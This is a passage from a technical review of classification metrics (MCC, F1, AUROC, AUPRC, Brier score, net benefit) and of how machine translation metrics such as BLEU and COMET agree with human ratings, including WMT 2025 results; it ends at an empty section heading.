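Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argue that every field should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1 for binary classification. Their main reason is that MCC is high only if a classifier does well on both classes. They illustrate this with six invented confusion matrices. In one, 91 of 100 patients are sick, and the classifier finds 90 of them but recognises none of the nine healthy patients. Accuracy is 0.90 and F1 is 0.95, but MCC is −0.03. In another, with 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, the classifier finds 47 of the sick but only 5 of the healthy. F1 is 0.66 and MCC is 0.07. MCC is low in all six cases, while accuracy, F1 or both look respectable in three.

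The classifier does badly on at least one class in every case, so a metric that requires success on both was certain to look good. The cases don't show that both classes matter equally. The interpretation of Chicco and Jurman's real example also depends on that assumption. In it, classifiers used gene activity to tell 40 colon cancer patients from 22 healthy people. K-nearest neighbours came first by F1 (0.87) and accuracy (0.80), while gradient boosting came first by MCC (0.55 against 0.48). K-nearest neighbours found 92% of the cancers and recognised 52% of the healthy people, compared with 85% and 69% for gradient boosting. A doctor who worries most about missed cancers could reasonably choose k-nearest neighbours. The ranking is also uncertain, even averaged over ten repeats, because each test set had only about 12 people.

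The main mathematical objection to MCC is that it depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are actually positive. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show the dependence by rewriting the formula:

MCC = (recall + specificity − 1) × √(φ(1 − φ) / (β(1 − β)))

Here φ is the prevalence and β is the share of cases that the classifier calls positive. If a classifier has a recall and specificity of 0.9 and half the cases are positive, β is 0.5, the square root is 1, and MCC is 0.80. If only 1% are positive, β is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.108. The square root is about 0.32, and MCC falls to about 0.26, although recall and specificity are unchanged.

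MCC's dependence on prevalence is useful for some purposes. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 are sick, that classifier raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The low MCC reflects the false alarms, but balanced accuracy is 0.90 at either prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, criticises balanced accuracy for this reason.

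MCC depends on the proportion of positives in the data, so Chicco and colleagues advise against comparing it across datasets. In their example, one classifier has a recall and specificity of 0.7 on a balanced dataset, and another has 0.8 for both on a dataset with 5% positives. The second classifier is better on both measures but has a lower MCC, 0.3 against 0.4.

MCC can also mislead a developer working on a single model. In an example from *Mind your prevalence!*, the developer restricts a model to the half of the cases it is suited for. Sensitivity rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.89, but MCC drops from 0.520 to 0.377 because prevalence is higher in that half, at 0.9 instead of 0.6.

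A low MCC is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is guessing. In another example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier with a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95 has an MCC of 0.136 at a prevalence of 0.1%. The clinic's test has almost the same MCC, 0.135, even though it wrongly labels four out of five healthy patients as sick. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) points out that any formula that reduces four counts to one number must give the same value to many different sets of counts.

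All these calculations assume that the reference labels are correct. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) works out what happens when they are not. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, the classifier's recall and specificity are both 0.8, and the labellers made independent mistakes on 10% of each class. The labels now mark 180 cases as positive, but half of those are really negative. The classifier flags 72 of the 90 real positives and 18 of the 90 mislabelled negatives, so its recall appears to be 0.5 instead of 0.8, and its MCC 0.26 instead of 0.41.

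When the classifier and the labels share mistakes, the scores are inflated instead. In Foody's extreme case, the classifier is no better than a coin toss, and the labels are wrong for 30% of each class, always on cases the classifier also gets wrong. With 100 cases in each class, the true table has 50 in every cell, but the apparent table has 80 correct and 20 incorrect predictions per class. This raises the MCC from 0 to 0.60. A milder version could arise whenever a model and its labellers find the same cases confusing.

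### Scores over all thresholds

Many classifiers give each case a score, such as a probability of disease, and the user chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Each threshold produces its own confusion matrix. Two curves summarise these matrices. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Researchers usually report the area under one of these curves (AUROC or AUPRC), and the label "AUC" can refer to either.

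AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUPRC has no such simple meaning. Researchers usually estimate AUPRC by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive case in the ranking.

Suppose a classifier ranks ten cases, and the two positives come second and fourth. Of the 16 possible pairs of a positive and a negative, 13 are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.81. Precision is 1/2 at the first positive and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.50. The ranking contains two mistakes, each a negative placed just above a positive, and a developer could correct either:

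| Top four cases (six negatives follow) | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| − + − + (original) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| + − − + (upper mistake corrected) | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| − + + − (lower mistake corrected) | 0.88 | 0.58 |

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this pattern is general. Correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate, using each positive case's score as a threshold. AUPRC divides each of those rates by the share of all cases that score above the threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC more.

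Prevalence also affects the two areas differently. If each negative in the example became ten negatives with the same score, AUROC would stay at 0.81, but average precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.09.

### The dispute over rare classes

Researchers often recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare, arguing that AUROC makes classifiers look too good. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats this advice and tests a classifier on data that include card transactions, 0.17% of which are fraudulent. The concern has some basis. A classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 5% looks good on an ROC curve, but with 100 positives among 10,000 cases it produces 495 false alarms and only 90 correct ones.

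McDermott and colleagues reply that a metric for comparing models should rise for the right improvements, and that how high its values look is irrelevant. In their view, which improvements are right depends on how the model will be used, not on how rare the positives are. They searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommended AUPRC for classes of unequal size. Of these, 167 cited no source and 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

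Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested the claim that class imbalance inflates AUROC. They simulated three classifiers of fixed quality on datasets of 10,000 cases with 50%, 10% or 1% positives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The typical AUROC did not change with prevalence, and neither did the ranking of the classifiers. AUPRC changed drastically, and neither subtracting the value for random guessing nor dividing by it removed the effect.

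AUROC can still be the wrong measure for someone who will act only on the top of the ranking. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, found that AUROC agreed much less with precision among the top predictions when negatives greatly outnumbered positives. Richardson and colleagues suggest computing the area only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 10%. But in their dataset with 1% positives, that limit allows 990 false positives and at most 100 true positives. A useful limit would have to be far lower, so the choice of limit depends on prevalence.

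AUPRC has a further problem when a dataset mixes groups with different prevalence. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are accurate for the lower-prevalence group, and positives in that group are rare enough, the correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly be within the higher-prevalence group. They also simulated model selection with two groups, at 5% and 1% prevalence. Selecting by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups.

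Their evidence from real data is weaker. They split each of four public datasets by sex and by race, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. The bias grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905), but that correlation is based on only eight comparisons.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and also where missed cases do serious harm, as in cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory can afford to test only the most promising molecules. Their argument for screening is incomplete because it shows only that AUROC is better than AUPRC. By their own reasoning, a screening metric should give extra weight to mistakes low in the ranking, but AUROC weights all mistakes equally.

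Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, propose making MCC the standard metric, although it requires a classification threshold. Some researchers report both AUROC and average precision. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses AUROC to assess the ranking as a whole and average precision for the patients at the top of it.

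### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Neither area depends on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

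A proper scoring rule scores the predicted probabilities directly. A rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the correct probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. The best known is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

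Suppose it rains on 7 of 10 days. Anna forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day, and Ben forecasts 100%. If any forecast above 50% counts as "rain", both have an accuracy of 0.70. Anna's Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10, or 0.21. Ben's is (7 × 0² + 3 × 1²) / 10, or 0.30, so Anna does better.

The score rewards honest forecasts only because the differences are squared. With plain differences, Anna's average error would be 0.42 and Ben's 0.30, so forecasters could improve their scores by exaggerating. When the differences are squared, a forecast of q for an event with true probability p has an expected score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p.

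A forecaster with no skill can get a good Brier score when the outcome is rare. If a disease affects 1% of people, giving everyone a 1% risk produces a score of 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0, without distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk people. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is compared with this baseline.

Van Calster and colleagues use the same idea to criticise metrics based on a single threshold. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% with ADNEX, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations to treat one malignant tumour properly. If 100 women each have a 20% risk, doctors using a correct model would recommend advanced surgery for all of them, and the model's accuracy would be 20%. With a faulty model that puts the risk at 5%, they would recommend it for none, and the accuracy would be 80%. Accuracy is improper here because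 a wrong model can score higher than the correct one. In this example, the faulty model leads to 20 undertreated cancers, which at nine to one count for more than the 80 unnecessary operations.

### Choosing a metric by its formal properties

Another approach is to list the properties that a good metric should have and prove which metrics have them. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, do this for metrics computed from a confusion matrix. Three of their properties matter most:

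- Monotonicity: correcting an error always improves the score.
- Constant baseline: random guessing gets the same score on average, however many cases the guesser calls positive.
- Distance: the gap between the best possible score and the actual one behaves like a distance, so if two labellings are both close to a third, they can't be far from each other. This helps when the reference labels are themselves only approximate.

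Accuracy lacks a constant baseline. Randomly calling half of the clinic's patients sick would give an accuracy of about 0.50, while randomly calling 94 of them sick would give about 0.90, close to the test's 0.91. F1 lacks both a constant baseline and the distance property. Of the three properties, MCC and balanced accuracy lack only distance.

No metric can have all three properties. The proof uses four items, of which only item 1 is truly positive. Let x be the distance between the true labelling and one that marks only one item, a negative one, as positive. Let y be the distance if the labelling marks item 1 and one negative item, and z the distance if it marks two negative items.

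A random guess of one positive is right a quarter of the time, so its average distance is 3x/4. A random guess of two positives includes item 1 half the time, so its average distance is (y + z)/2. A constant baseline makes these averages equal, which gives 3x = 2y + 2z. The labelling that marks items 1 and 2 is at distance y from each of the labellings that mark only one of those items. Those two are at distance x from each other, so x is at most 2y. Putting this into the equation gives 3x ≥ x + 2z, so x ≥ z. Two wrong positives are therefore no worse than one, which contradicts monotonicity.

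Gösgens and colleagues would usually give up the distance property. They recommend either MCC or "symmetric balanced accuracy", which is the average of recall, specificity, precision and the share of negative predictions that are correct. When a distance is needed, they suggest the arccosine of MCC, whose baseline is only approximately constant.

They also checked whether the choice of metric matters in practice. For a rain forecasting service, they compared six versions of one model that differed only in the threshold. Accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed in 96.5% of comparisons, because accuracy was higher at high thresholds and balanced accuracy was higher at low ones. On a sentiment dataset with five unequal classes, FastText ranked fifth of seven systems by accuracy and second by F1. Disagreements were rarer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with classes of equal size.

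Gösgens and colleagues suggest that metrics with more of the desirable properties tend to agree with one another. Their rain data only partly support this. F1, which has few of the properties, disagreed with MCC in 3.4% of comparisons, while symmetric balanced accuracy disagreed with MCC in 11.4% and balanced accuracy in 52.0%.

The result also depends on which properties are on the list. None of them requires a classifier's score to stay the same when prevalence changes but recall and specificity do not. Balanced accuracy would meet that requirement, but MCC would not. Balanced accuracy does worse in the table partly because it changes when the true and predicted labels are swapped, which many users would not mind.

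### Choosing a metric by the problem

Medical researchers have tried instead to start from what the metric will be used for. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) offers guidelines and tools for choosing metrics for medical image analysis according to the features of the problem. More than 70 specialists in imaging, machine learning, statistics and medicine developed the framework. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) covers the mistakes it is meant to prevent. The developers predict that the framework will improve research and speed up the use of AI in clinics, but agreement among experts does not show that the metrics they recommend pick the systems that help patients most.

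Nor do experts always agree. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes MCC as particularly valuable for unequal classes. It warns that precision, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence, but the same warning applies to MCC. Van Calster and colleagues, who reviewed 32 measures for medical prediction, do not include MCC among those they consider essential. They recommend AUROC, two plots of the predicted probabilities, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit:

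net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the decision threshold, which reflects how many false positives a doctor would accept for each true positive. For the 100 women with a 20% risk and a threshold of 10%, the correct model has a net benefit of 0.20 − 0.80/9, or 0.11, and the faulty one has 0. Unlike accuracy, net benefit therefore ranks the models correctly, but only because someone has chosen the threshold. Doctors from different countries put the threshold for ADNEX between 5% and 40%.

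The formulas alone can't determine whether the clinic's test is worth using. They show that F1 leaves out true negatives and that an accuracy of 0.91 is poor when 95% of patients are sick. But compared with treating everyone, the test spares one healthy patient unnecessary treatment and misses five sick ones. It is worth using only if treating a healthy person does more than five times as much harm as missing a sick one. That might be true of a mild disease with a dangerous treatment, but judging whether it is requires medical knowledge.

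## Agreement with human ratings in machine translation

Researchers check translation metrics against people's ratings because no formula can settle whether a translation is good. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers collect translations of the same texts from many systems, have people rate them, and rank metrics by how well they agree with the ratings. The ranking changed sharply in 2025, when BLEU finished ahead of several learned metrics that many researchers had expected to replace it.

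### How BLEU works

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. A word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so if the reference has "the" twice, "the the the the the the" gets a p₁ of 2/6. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the reference's length and c is the translation's. Without the penalty, a system could score well by translating only the easy words.

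Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat":

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU | BLEU with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the dog | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| the cat sat on | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| on the mat sat the cat | 6/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |

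The last two translations keep the meaning but share no four-word sequence with the reference, so p₄ is 0 and the product is 0. Smoothing avoids this by replacing the zero match count with a small number, here 0.5. Even with smoothing, both translations score lower than the one that says the cat is on a dog.

Zero match counts rarely matter when researchers calculate BLEU for a whole system, because they add up the matches from every passage before dividing. They usually multiply the score by 100, so a BLEU of 0.26 becomes 26 points.

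### How a learned metric works

COMET is a family of learned metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe the version called COMET-22, which starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that has already learned from text in about 100 languages. Training then goes roughly as follows:

1. The developers collect translations that people have scored. COMET-22 used ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019 and one further collection.
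2. The language model turns the source text, the translation and the reference into three lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. A small network combines the three lists into a predicted score.
4. The training program compares the prediction with the human score and adjusts the network and the language model to reduce the squared error. It repeats this over the whole collection.

COMETKiwi, a variant of COMET, does not use a reference translation, so it can score translations of texts that nobody has translated. YiSi-1 and BERTScore use the same kind of language model as COMET to match words by meaning, but they are not trained on human ratings.

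A learned metric can give a high score to "a cat was sitting on the mat", which BLEU scores low. However, it is trained only on people's ratings of certain systems on certain kinds of text, so its predictions may be poor for a language, subject or type of error that was rare in the training data.

### How people rate translations

WMT used two rating methods in 2025. In error span annotation (ESA), a rater marks each error as minor or major and then rates the translation on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). In multidimensional quality metrics (MQM), the rater also classifies each error by type, and a formula calculates the score, generally subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one.

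Human raters and automatic metrics can miss the same differences between translations. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared document translations under several conditions. Human ESA scores for two of them, DOC and MIX, averaged 86.1 and 86.9 and were equivalent under a statistical test. All 14 metrics also scored the two conditions as equivalent. The metrics that take whole documents as input showed the largest differences, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. A metric could therefore agree well with ESA ratings and still miss whatever separates the two conditions.

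### Reiter's review of BLEU

Reiter collected the studies that compared BLEU with human judgments up to mid-2017. He searched the titles in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers, for terms such as "metric validity" and "correlation human", and added every report on the WMT metrics competition. He kept studies that gave a correlation for standard BLEU over at least five systems or five texts and did not repeat earlier results. This left 34 papers with 284 correlations.

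By the medical thresholds he borrowed (0.85 for high, 0.70 for medium), correlations were mostly medium or high only for whole translation systems. They were poor for individual translations, and also for programs that generate text from data, whether he looked at systems or single texts.

Where a paper tried several versions of BLEU and stated no preference, Reiter used the one that agreed best with human ratings, which favours BLEU. But some papers were presenting a rival metric, which gave their authors a reason to show BLEU doing badly. Giving each paper equal weight produced similar figures, so the results were not mainly due to papers that reported many correlations.

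Even for whole translation systems, the correlations varied widely between years. These are the WMT figures for news translation between English and German:

| Year | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
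| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

For English to German, the correlation between BLEU scores and human rankings was −0.43 in 2009, so BLEU tended to give higher scores to systems that people ranked lower, but in 2013 it was 0.83. Only six of the 20 correlations reach 0.70. Reiter concludes that the agreement depends heavily on the systems, the texts and the way people rate the output, which makes it hard to predict for a new case.

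Part of the swing may be chance. With ten systems, a metric unrelated to quality would produce Spearman correlations with a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33, so −0.43 would not be very surprising. The apparent improvement is also hard to interpret, because WMT reported Spearman correlations until 2013 and Pearson correlations from 2014, and a single very bad system can raise a Pearson correlation. But these explanations don't show that BLEU is valid. If ten systems are too few to tell a good metric from a useless one, a high correlation in one year is also weak evidence that BLEU measures quality.

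Reiter supports using BLEU for diagnosis, meaning quick checks by developers who want to discard bad ideas. He rejects three other uses:

- evaluating systems that do something other than translate
- evaluating individual texts
- serving as the main evidence for a scientific claim, such as that a new method beats an old one

In "A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU", Ehud Reiter objects to using BLEU as scientific evidence because its correlations with human ratings vary, studies measuring outcomes for real users are lacking, and it may favor some technologies over others. Earlier researchers had suggested that BLEU compares systems fairly only if they work in similar ways. Reiter could not test this because many papers did not say what technology their systems used. The question became more pressing soon afterwards, as neural networks replaced older translation methods. The review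 covers only BLEU, so it gives no reason to think that another metric would have done better.

### What distorts agreement figures

The measured agreement between a metric and human ratings depends on both the metric and how researchers calculate agreement. The best-known problem is outlying systems. Mathur and colleagues excluded them, and WMT later moved to measures based on the order of the systems instead of the size of the gaps between their scores.

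Outliers also affect correlations for single passages. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* describes a passage that every system translates perfectly except one, which makes a trivial error. Suppose people score four translations 100, 100, 100 and 99. Pearson correlation ignores the scale, so the 99 has the same effect as a 0, and a metric's correlation for that passage depends entirely on whether it scores the flawed translation below the others.

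Researchers use sentinel metrics to expose other distortions. These are models deliberately denied information that a real metric would need. One receives only the source text and predicts how well systems will translate it. Another receives only the translation, so it can assess fluency but not accuracy. If a sentinel metric scores well on agreement with human ratings, either the method of measuring agreement is flawed or the test is too easy.

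The following item-level figures for English to German at WMT 2024 show how much the choice matters:

| Metric | Pearson, all passages pooled | Pearson within each passage, averaged | Pairwise accuracy with ties | Pearson on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET (learned) | 0.459 | 0.404 | 0.530 | 0.443 |
| COMET-22 (learned) | 0.311 | 0.381 | 0.482 | 0.322 |
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.431 | 0.151 |
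| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.517 | 0.223 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.429 | 0.000 |

Pooling passages of different difficulty produces the most obvious distortion. The sentinel that uses only the source gives all translations of a passage the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Its pooled correlation is still higher than BLEU's, because it predicts which passages are hard. Its correlation falls to zero when the comparison includes only translations of the same passage.

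People often give two translations the same score, especially when both are perfect, but most metrics produce long decimals that almost never match exactly. WMT therefore uses a pairwise accuracy that counts a metric's tie as correct if people also tied the pair. A calibration step treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which is chosen to maximize the metric's accuracy. For example, if people score three translations 100, 100 and 80, and a metric scores them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.70, the metric gets two of the three pairs right without calibration and all three if differences below 0.02 count as ties.

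The sentinel metric that uses only the source text ties every pair, so its accuracy of 0.429 must be the share of pairs that people tied. BLEU's accuracy was 0.431, so for this language pair, using it to compare two translations of a passage was hardly better than calling every pair a tie.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes the measure in the last column of the table. For every two translations of the same passage, the measure takes the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores, then computes a single Pearson correlation over all these differences. It never compares translations of different passages, and it gives large errors more weight than small ones. Under this measure, the sentinel that is given only the translation ranks 16th of 26, down from 6th under pairwise accuracy.

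The choice of measure can also change whether an automatic metric appears to outperform human raters. On English–German data from 2023, researchers treated two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. Pairwise accuracy with ties ranked them 5th and 8th, behind several automatic metrics, while the new measure ranked them 1st and 2nd. However, one extreme score can still distort the new measure. It was also chosen partly because it ranks human raters first, so that ranking is not independent evidence that they are better.

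### Soft pairwise accuracy

The remaining problem at the system level is that a new sample of passages might reverse the order of two nearly equal systems. WMT now handles this with soft pairwise accuracy, which uses p-values to express how certain the order of each pair is under the human ratings and under the metric.

For systems A and B, the p-value is the probability of seeing A lead by at least as much as it did if the two were equally good. A value near 0 is strong evidence for A, a value near 1 is strong evidence for B, and 0.5 favours neither. To estimate it, researchers randomly swap the two systems' scores on each passage, recalculate the lead, and repeat this 1,000 times. They do so once with the human scores and once with the metric's. Then:

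soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|)

Four invented pairs show how it differs from plain pairwise accuracy:

| Situation | p (human) | p (metric) | Plain | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nearly undecided, leaning opposite ways | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Both confident in the same system | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| People confident, metric nearly undecided | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
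| Both confident in opposite systems | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.04 |

Plain accuracy treats the first and last rows as equally bad and the middle two as equally good, while the soft version distinguishes the rows within each pair. A weakness of the soft version is how it handles BLEU. Recomputing BLEU from its matches for every resample would be slow, so researchers average the BLEU scores of single passages instead, even though a whole system's BLEU score is not an average of passage scores.

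### The 2025 results

For WMT 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, most with around 20 translation systems. The raters included older metrics, newly submitted ones and 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted to give a score. The averages below cover the 14 language pairs with reference translations. System-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy, and item-level figures are pairwise accuracy with ties.

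| Rater | Type | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge that reasons first and sees the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Word similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.539 |
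| COMETKiwi | Learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel | Sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel | Sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models ranked systems best, although GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 date from 2025 and their developers have since released stronger models. At the item level, the best metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which is trained on human ratings. COMETKiwi did worse at both levels than a sentinel metric that had no access to the source text.

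BLEU's lead over COMET-22 is substantial only at the system level. At the item level the gap is 0.004, which has no practical importance. BLEU also leads at the system level under plain pairwise accuracy, so the soft measure did not cause this result. BLEU ordered 76.7% of system pairs as people did, compared with 70.1% for COMET-22 and 84.9% for GPT-4.1. The soft measure mainly separated the raters into more statistically distinct groups, 20 instead of 10.

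Language models probably score low at the item level because they tend to grade in round numbers, which gives many translations identical scores. The sentinel that ties everything scored 0.193, so people tied about 19% of pairs. A metric that ordered every pair at random, with no ties, would get half of the rest right and score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.176, but they are unlikely to judge translations worse than chance. Calibration can turn small differences into ties, but it can't break an exact tie. Two systems rarely have the same average over many passages, so the problem mostly disappears at the system level. If this is right, asking the models for finer grades or for direct comparisons would help more than switching to a stronger model.

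### Why the learned metrics fell behind

Earlier results had mostly favoured learned metrics. In the 2021 study by Kocmi and colleagues, an early version of COMET agreed best with human ratings. The 2022 WMT findings were subtitled "Stop Using BLEU". In 2024, COMET-22 also scored higher than BLEU for English to German on all four measures of agreement.

Lavie and colleagues say the reversal needs more analysis, but they list several changes that might explain it. The organisers had chosen source texts that were hard to translate. The passages were whole paragraphs, so there were fewer of them per language pair. The task also covered more languages than before, and the translations varied more in quality. Some were in the wrong dialect or script, which automatic raters often failed to detect.

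Several of these changes would affect COMET-22 more than BLEU, because the ratings used to train COMET-22 came mostly from single sentences, older translation systems and a smaller set of languages. BLEU has no training data, but it depends on the reference translations and did worse for language pairs where these were poor. The mix of good and bad systems may also have helped BLEU, since a crude metric can tell a broken system from a good one, and every weak system adds many pairs of systems that are easy to rank.

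Another explanation is that developers now tune translation systems to score well on learned metrics, which makes those scores less informative. When the organisers left out the systems most likely to have been tuned, COMET-22 and BLEU were nearly equal, at 0.770 and 0.769. This explains BLEU's lead, but not why COMET lost the advantage it had in earlier years.

The main results are somewhat uncertain because they measure agreement with only one round of human ratings. Most translations received two independent ESA ratings, but the second set arrived too late for the main analysis. Results also differ widely among the 14 language pairs included in the average.

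BLEU could not be used for English to Italian and English to Maasai, the two language pairs without reference translations. On these pairs, the highest system-level scores for agreement with human ratings were 0.764 for GEMBA-v2, which prompts GPT-4.1 mini, and 0.740 for a method based on the open model Qwen 3. COMETKiwi, a learned metric, scored 0.517. For someone translating into a language with few existing translations, a prompted language model would have been a better metric than COMETKiwi.

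### How large a difference matters

Lavie and colleagues used the 2025 data to estimate how many points of BLEU indicate a real difference between systems. For every pair of systems, they tested whether the human scores differed significantly and recorded the gap in metric scores. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference in human scores for each size of gap, assuming that a larger gap never lowers this probability. For BLEU, the probability reaches 80% at a gap of 3.0 points.

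They repeated the exercise with a different question, which was how large a gap must be before the metric's own scores differ significantly:

| Metric | Gap for 80% confidence that the metric's difference is significant | Gap for 80% confidence that the human difference is significant |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 (0 to 1 scale) | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

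The BLEU gap needed for a significant difference in human ratings is three to four times as large as the gap needed for statistical significance in BLEU. A gain of 1.5 BLEU points is usually statistically significant, but researchers can't be confident that people would notice it. In 2020, NiuTrans had a lead of this kind over a system that human raters preferred.

The 3.0-point threshold comes from pooled data on 14 language pairs, which may need different thresholds. It also depends on how many passages people rated, because with more passages a smaller difference in human ratings becomes significant. A gap below 3.0 can therefore reflect a real improvement that the human evaluation was too small to confirm. Lavie and colleagues warn against using the thresholds as a substitute for significance tests or human evaluation.

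### An unfamiliar language

*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) tested whether lack of training data was the whole reason that learned metrics fell behind. If it was, they should do badly on Esperanto, because neither COMET-22 nor MetricX-24, another learned metric, was trained on ratings of Esperanto translations. The test used 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto. One person per direction saw translations from three systems in random order and picked the best and the worst.

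The table gives the share of pairs of translations that each metric put in the same order as the rater:

| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| chrF++ | 55.8% | 67.2% |
| COMET-22 | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| MetricX-24 | 66.3% | 70.8% |

The learned metrics scored higher in both directions. Removing two sentences per direction because of ties left 98 sentences and 294 pairs in each. Random guessing on that many pairs would usually score within about 6 percentage points of 50%, so BLEU and chrF++ did no better than guessing when the output was Esperanto. In the other direction, COMET-22's lead over BLEU was about 13 pairs, which could easily be chance.

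De Gibert and de Gibert chose chrF++ as their main metric because of the 2025 WMT results, but their own raters agreed better with the learned metrics. The choice made little difference in this case, since all four metrics followed similar trends when ranking the systems.

These results conflict with those of WMT less directly than they seem to. The Esperanto study compared single sentences from three systems, and BLEU's advantage in 2025 was negligible at the item level. Both raters were also authors of the study and spoke Esperanto as a second language. Esperanto is also a mild test of how metrics handle an unfamiliar language, because the language models underlying both learned metrics were trained on text that included Esperanto, and about 80% of its vocabulary comes from Romance languages. The study shows that a metric can work for a language without any human ratings in that language,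 but not how far this extends to languages less like those in the training data.

### An unfamiliar subject

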